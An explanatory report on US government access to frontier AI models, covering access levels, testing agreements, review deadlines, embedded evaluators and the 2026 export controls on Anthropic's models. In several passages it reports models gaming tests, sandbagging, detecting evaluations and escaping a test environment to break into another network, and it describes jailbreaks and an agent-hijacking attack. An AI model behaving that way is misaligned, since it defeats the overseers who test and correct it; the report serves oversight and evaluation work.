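# Who should oversee government access to frontier AI models

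## What government access to AI models means and who decides on it

Government access to AI models means that public officials can examine, test or use the most capable AI systems, often before their developers offer them to customers. In the United States, the main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and works through voluntary agreements with companies.

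An office with this kind of access learns things that few people outside the company know. Before the public hears of a new model, the office may learn that the model can break into computer networks. It may also have a version without the safeguards in the one customers use. So it matters who runs the office, who can dismiss its head, and who checks how it uses what it learns. Congress has not yet passed a law that settles these questions.

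### Models, weights and outputs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributors, uses "frontier AI" in much the same loose sense.

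A law needs a precise definition of a frontier model because the frontier keeps moving. *California SB 53* (2025) defines one as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. A developer can calculate that figure in advance, but computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and the statute requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead uses hacking ability to define the "covered frontier models" that the federal government reviews. Hacking ability is closer to what officials worry about, but nobody can be sure whether the order covers a model until someone has tested it.

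Training repeatedly adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them the most essential part of an AI system. Some developers publish their weights, and a government agency can download these open-weight models like anyone else. The question of government access therefore arises mainly for models whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

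A model's outputs are the answers it returns, which can be text, computer code, images, or actions such as running a program. Its internals are everything behind those outputs, including the weights, the activity inside the model while it works on a question, any reasoning the developer hides from customers, and the records of training. Customers of a closed model normally see only its outputs. An official who sees the internals can also try to find out why the model gave an answer, but then holds material far more worth stealing than the outputs.

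### What testers look for before release

Bengio and colleagues define an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts. It can take place before or after release. An evaluation before release is meant to reveal dangers while the developer can still add safeguards, restrict which customers get access, or delay the release.

California's statute covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage to property. It lists the ways a frontier model might contribute: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Testers look for early signs of these abilities. They may have a model find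 and exploit flaws in software, or run an uplift study, which compares how far people get at a task with and without the model. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), companies also agreed to watch for models that can control physical systems or copy themselves.

Much of the work is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to see what they can make it do. A prompt that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Safeguards make testing harder, because when a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, testers learn that its refusals held that time but very little about what it knows. Testers therefore also want a version with the refusals weakened or removed, which gives them an idea of what a user could extract with a successful jailbreak.

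Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models exploit loopholes in the tests and more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A model may also perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing itself can cause harm. Five U.S. senators recount in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, though nobody had told them to. An agency that runs unreleased models on its own machines takes on some of that risk.

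### Access holder, overseer and watchdog

The phrase "government oversight of AI" often covers three jobs that could go to different people. The access holder is the agency or person that can use or inspect a model. The overseer decides who gets that access and on what terms, and acts on test results, for instance by asking a developer to delay a release. The watchdog, which can be a court or a committee of Congress, checks the overseer.

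In June 2026 the Commerce Department was both an access holder and an overseer. It already had access to unreleased models through CAISI. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation.

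In August, U.S. senators wrote to six officials, including three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff, to ask which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk, who decides on restrictions, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. The senators were trying to provide oversight but had little information. Their list of recipients suggests how hard it was to tell from outside who the overseer was.

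Joining the two roles has some merit, because the people who ran a test understand its result and can act on it the same day. But a developer who thinks the test was wrong then has to complain to the department that ran it.

The US government has several kinds of office that could take on this work. A cabinet department, such as Commerce or the Treasury, is a large division of the executive branch led by a secretary whom the president chooses and can dismiss. An independent agency is a federal body outside the departments, usually led by several members whom the law has tried to protect from dismissal at will. A Senate-confirmed officer is someone the president nominates and the Senate must approve before they take office. The Constitution requires this approval for the executive branch's principal officers, as LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out. An inspector general audits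 and investigates a federal agency for waste, fraud and abuse, and the law intends the role to be independent and nonpartisan, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). These categories overlap, since a cabinet secretary, for example, is also a Senate-confirmed officer.

### Testing a model and putting it to work

Officials want access to frontier models both to find out what they can do and to use them, for example to search government software for flaws. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, which provides for a review of new models before release, President Trump issued a memorandum on national security uses of AI. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's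 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

California's statute makes the same distinction. A developer that gives a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it, so the developer does not yet have to publish the report required with a new release.

Testing a model and using it in daily work call for different terms. A tester may need the model without safeguards for a few weeks, for a handful of specialists. An agency that relies on a model in its daily work needs it for years, for a large staff, and has to know that it behaves predictably. If one agreement covers both, a copy supplied without safeguards for testing can quietly come into everyday use. Motives also differ, since an agency that hopes to use a model's hacking skill has a stake in what the tests find and how much others learn about the results.

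### How access began

The American arrangements grew out of promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies said they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and share information about risks with governments. They did not promise to give any agency a model. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies meant the promises to last only until regulation on the same matters came into force.

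Later that year President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST. Actual access came on 29 August 2024, when the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, as NIST reported in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The Congressional Research Service has since noted that the agreements lacked provisions for public transparency about the testing and left out the other frontier companies.

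President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been passed off as national security. The centre continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It was also told to serve as the industry's main contact in government and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it examines.

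On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. The agreements now covered all five major American developers, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI did not say in the announcement how many evaluations involved unreleased models or whether any led a developer to change its plans.

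Companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that an overseer without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the companies let it see. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. CAISI's own position is also insecure. Tom's Hardware noted that it had no permanent legal standing when it signed the May agreements, and a secretary who can rename a centre by announcement can presumably reshape it the same way.

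In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That autumn NIST's CAISI was renamed again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). Its duties stayed almost word for word the same. It is simpler to keep the name CAISI, which the May agreements use.

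### The choices in order

A legislator who wanted to regulate government access by law would first have to decide whether officials may see only a model's outputs or also its weights and other internals. The reviews of 2026 offer some evidence of what happens when the government improvises the other decisions. The next decision is whether an intelligence agency or a civilian one should hold access and, if it is civilian, whether a cabinet department can house the overseer without the secretary using it for other aims. Senate confirmation of the overseer's head is one possible protection, and an independent commission is a more ambitious one. Other proposals would give much of the work to an industry-funded body or to government-licensed private auditors. Britain and the European Union have already made some of these choices and can serve as a comparison. Under any design, the legislature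 would also have to decide who checks the overseer and how they can do so when much of the evidence is secret.

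## Deciding how much of a model officials may see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. Testers with black-box access can only send questions and read the answers. Those with grey-box access can also see some of the model's internals and have a limited ability to retrain it, while those with white-box access have full access to the internals. The terms come from earlier work on auditing. In 2024, a group including Stephen Casper, who also worked on the 2026 paper, argued that black-box testing was too weak for a serious audit, partly because it often missed jailbreaks.

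*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for the material around a model, such as source code, training data and internal documents. Plenty of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. For example, Charnock and colleagues think testers would struggle to find a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger) by questioning the model, even if they had all its training data.

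### From answers to weights

At the lowest level of access, an official uses the model as a customer would, with its safeguards on. This is enough to find obvious faults, and it exposes very little except the existence of a model the company has not yet announced. Any agency that plans to buy a model needs at least this level of access. It is a poor way to measure danger, because refusals interfere with testing and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

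Testers can still find serious problems without seeing a model's internals. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws looked harmless at first, but CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

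The next level of access is a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which developers already often supply to CAISI. Testers compare it with the ordinary version to learn how much the safeguards block. The risk is misuse more than theft, since without safeguards the model would help a dishonest tester break into a network. Specialists in hacking or biological weapons need this version, but an official who writes technical standards probably doesn't.

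A model's hidden reasoning, known as the chain of thought, helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or deliberately holds back (sandbagging). Rival developers would also want access to this reasoning because they could train their own models on it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and so gives a better estimate of the worst that a determined user could get from the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that the centre said a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. But fine-tuning may leave a tester with a more dangerous model than the developer supplied, and with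 examples that would help others make one.

At about the same level of access, a developer can reveal the probability that the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. A tester who also sees the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces. Charnock and colleagues warn that an expert can also use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

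Access to a model's internal activity goes deeper still. Researchers can train simple detectors, called probes, to find patterns in this activity that accompany lying or deliberate underperformance. On open-weight models, such methods have uncovered behaviour that questioning missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model by January 2026. In November OpenAI agreed to let the research company Goodfire study the internals of its models, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A skilled tester with enough data on a model's internal activity might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including some weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers inspect it there or through a controlled interface.

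If a developer already allows all of this, a copy of the weights adds fairly little to what a tester can learn. The copy mainly gives an agency independence, because it can run secret tests on an isolated network, where the developer cannot watch the tests, alter the model or withdraw it. But the agency has to guard the copy, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with unreleased models from every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. The case for handing over weights is therefore strongest when a test is classified and cannot run on the developer's machines.

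A legislator also has to decide which models officials may see. Companies use some models internally for months before release, and may never release others. An overseer who fears misuse by customers can wait until a model is nearly ready for sale, but one who fears that a developer could lose control of a model needs to see it earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during an internal test. Nguyen and colleagues want any agreement to cover internal systems. Officials would then also learn a good deal about the company's research and commercial plans.

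*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside testers get only black-box access, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Governments have had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues propose varying the level of access: black-box for a minor update, grey-box for a large jump in ability, and white-box where the decision to release depends on the result. They think companies could clearly provide grey-box access today. Varying access in this way seems a better basis for a law than one fixed level, which would be too intrusive for some models and too shallow for others.

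### What an access agreement has to settle

Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The White House left the agencies and the companies to decide what those requirements should be.

The purpose of access matters most, because the other terms depend on it. An agreement that allows access "for national security" permits almost anything. If it instead allows access until a stated date to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, everyone knows when the access ends, and officials may not quietly start using the model in their daily work.

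The agreement should also name the people who get access. Charnock and colleagues borrow several protections from other industries, including background screening, accounts that expire automatically and a rule that each person sees only what the job requires. Secret work also requires security clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that outside testing organizations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to a November 2026 report by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If an agency classifies its findings, company engineers without clearances may also be unable to read about the flaw they are supposed to fix. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting up three tiers in advance: public ratings, findings confidential to the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities.

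A log of who connected and what they did makes misuse easier to detect, but a developer who holds it can see which dangers worry the government. If only the agency has the log, nobody outside can check the agency, so a watchdog could hold a copy.

Deletion also involves a compromise. The agency should not keep test records or fine-tuned copies of the model indefinitely, because the records may contain working instructions for an attack and a fine-tuned copy is dangerous in itself. But other testers can check a result only if they can run the same version again. One solution is for the agency to delete its copies while the developer keeps the tested version for a fixed period.

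Trade secrets are a particular worry when the same evaluators visit several companies. For this reason, Anthropic does not routinely show the design of its models to the METR team in its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team also may not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

To prevent conflicts of interest, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic has also suggested a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. An official is more likely to have a conflict over the next job than over shares. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want rules that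 keep evaluation from becoming a route to a job at a frontier company.

Publication has been the hardest term to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text.

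OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, another testing organization, are more restrictive. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. A law could give government testers similar rights and apply them to redactions sought by other agencies as well as by companies.

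### How long a review may take

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected early users. The 30-day period therefore ends before this limited release, which may come well before the public one. The order has no provision for a review that is unfinished by then, and it rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so the developer can go ahead with the release.

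The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would make the review compulsory and give the government 30 days to complete it, extendable by another 30. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before releasing the model, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline. A Senate bill that opponents blocked would have allowed 45 days.

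If the law sets a deadline for an agency's review, it must also state whether silence counts as approval. If it does, the agency has a reason to work quickly, and staff shortages cannot hold up a product for months. But an overworked agency might let a model through without examining it properly, and a developer might gain by handing over documents late. Starting the review period only once testers have everything the agreement promises would remove that incentive. If silence counts as refusal, the public is better protected, but a slow or hostile agency can block a model by doing nothing, so the developer would need a quick appeal to someone else.

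None of the three periods is obviously long enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. If the American periods run in calendar days, 28 days of testing would leave two days of a 30-day review for set-up, argument and a decision. It would leave 17 days of a 45-day review and 32 of the full 60 days in the House bill.

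Companies have usually allowed much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually identify only obvious weaknesses and lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer review causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version it sells may differ from the one the government tested.

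### A thirty-day review, day by day

The following schedule shows how quickly 30 calendar days can be used up. The seven days of first tests match the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams of six are the same size as the team that METR has at Anthropic and the one that Apollo planned for OpenAI. Everything else in the schedule is illustrative.

| Days | Stage | Staff | Work |
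|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Set-up | Four engineers, one security officer, one contact at the developer | Open accounts, start the log, confirm which version the developer has supplied |
| 6–12 | First tests | Two teams of six, one for hacking and one for biology | Run existing tests with and without safeguards |
| 13–20 | Further tests | The same twelve people | Repeat unclear results, fine-tune the model, try new attacks |
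| 21–26 | Dispute | Three reviewers who did not run the tests, and the developer's experts | Hear objections and repeat the contested tests |
| 27–30 | Decision | The overseer and two advisers | Set conditions, ask for a delay or raise no objection |

Suppose that by day 20 the hacking team has seen the model break into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The developer replies that the team tested a version without safeguards, and that the filters on the commercial product would stop such an attack. The reviewers repeat the test with the filters on, and the model succeeds once in twenty attempts. The two sides now agree on the facts but not on whether one success in twenty is acceptable, and the overseer has to decide by day 30.

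The schedule has no spare time. If the developer supplies an improved model on day 18, the teams can either test only the differences or start again and run out of time. The developer could then release the model with the work unfinished under the executive order, whereas an extension under the House bill would give the teams time to repeat everything. The dispute stage would be the easiest to cut, but then the developer would have no chance to correct a mistaken test before the overseer acts on it.

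### Evaluators inside the company

A review before release examines a model at one moment, while evaluators placed inside the company can follow it from training onward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such "embedded evaluators" one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. He published the outline on 30 November and wants the evaluators to have "employee-like access". In an earlier essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he described their job as checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trains its models. They would have no power to stop a release. The outline gives that power to the government under a separate principle on testing, as Common Dreams reported.

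Anthropic voluntarily began giving outside evaluators access in October 2026. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

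OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations in November are narrower. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce, another research group, has six weeks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also choose which employees some of the evaluators may interview. That removes much of the benefit of being in the building, because evaluators may learn most from employees the company would not have chosen.

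More access also means far more to read. Outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects METR's team at Anthropic to face the same problem, and told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, 2026).

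### Resident inspectors and the risk of closeness

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly long posted its own inspectors at operating nuclear plants. These examiners and inspectors work for the government, and the companies they oversee can neither choose nor remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, chose their evaluators, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would be closer to bank examiners and nuclear inspectors.

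Officials stationed at a company can grow too close to it, even when they are public employees. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, led a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Staff there said supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so pursued problems less forcefully. Regulators try to limit this by rotating staff. The nuclear commission has traditionally limited how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and Krell notes that rotating teams supervise large banks.

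There is little evidence yet from AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. However, in May METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was already working with Anthropic on other projects, and this did not keep it from criticizing the company. But its team had not yet moved into Anthropic's offices, and it will take a year or two of published findings to tell whether the move changes anything.

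Even an evaluator who stays independent may have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that Amodei's outline as a whole would lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before with official approval. Rotation cannot prevent that, but a law could require the company to answer each finding in writing by a set date and let the evaluators take an inadequate answer straight to the overseer.

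## How the United States reviewed new models in 2026

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI, so the White House and executive departments set the terms of access themselves, often one model at a time. They started from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. An executive order can tell officials how to use powers that Congress has already granted, but as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, it cannot create new duties or penalties for companies.

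The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials when the company announced it in April. Officials then argued for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the reviews should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order deals with new models. It gave the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified benchmark (a secret set of standard tests) and a voluntary framework for access. The defense secretary was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The homeland security secretary was to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),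 which helps defend civilian networks.

They had to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both White House officials, and the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST. So the Commerce Department had only an advisory role in designing the new system, despite CAISI's experience with testing.

The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Its designers also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after first consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The order does not mention Commerce at this stage. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

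Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. It can then give the government up to 30 days' access. Finally, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Early access is meant to let the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weak points before attackers have the same tool. But it is also a commercial advantage, and the order contains no criteria for choosing who gets it.

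The clause at the end of section 3 that rules out mandatory licences only prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power. It does not take away powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to hold officials to the 30 days or to contest a designation.

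The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not make clear which organizations would do the technical work. The table shows what the government did next.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided | Legal basis | What the public could read | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce secretary | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Anthropic's statement and a leaked letter | Licence application to Commerce, or a lawsuit |
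| 26 June–9 July | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices made the request | None; OpenAI agreed | OpenAI's announcement and press reports | None |
| August | Testing framework | White House and the agencies in the order | Executive Order 14409 | Not the text | Unknown |
| 29 September | Accord on AI safety | President and six companies | None; a voluntary promise | The one-page text | None |
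| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | President | None cited in the announcement | Its leaders and tasks | None |
| 3 December | Dates for hiring auditors and setting standards | The Force and the six companies | The voluntary accord | A White House statement | None |

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organizations that use it to defend their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments and several private groups spent weeks before the release trying to break Fable's safeguards.

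Amazon researchers then found a prompt that got past some of them. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's employees, could use the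 two models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, which had to switch both models off for everyone.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Several lawyers doubted that either provision covered access to Fable, because customers receive answers from the model but not its weights or source code. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and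 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain" and noted that Lutnick had used a rule about certain countries to restrict people from all countries.

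In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers could fit that definition if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But to justify banning every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

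David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version, which was that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and reluctantly imposed the controls when it refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the controls did little to keep the technique from attackers.

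Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said CAISI, not his bureau, makes such assessments. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Commerce did not need their agreement to send the letter.

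Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had followed the notice procedure in the export statute, and who would decide when to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a software company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable, sued the government. It dropped the case in early July because Commerce had lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). No court therefore ruled on whether Lutnick had the power he used, and a future secretary could try the same thing.

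Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president had signed an order four weeks earlier under which no model needed approval.

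Many observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal punishment for criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but in September a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case. These events don't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the department had published its reasons in June.

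### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser requested, but did not order, that OpenAI at first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the talks said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

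About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. This difference matters because if officials approved the list, they could presumably also have removed a customer. OpenAI accepted the request as the quickest route to a wide release, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders.

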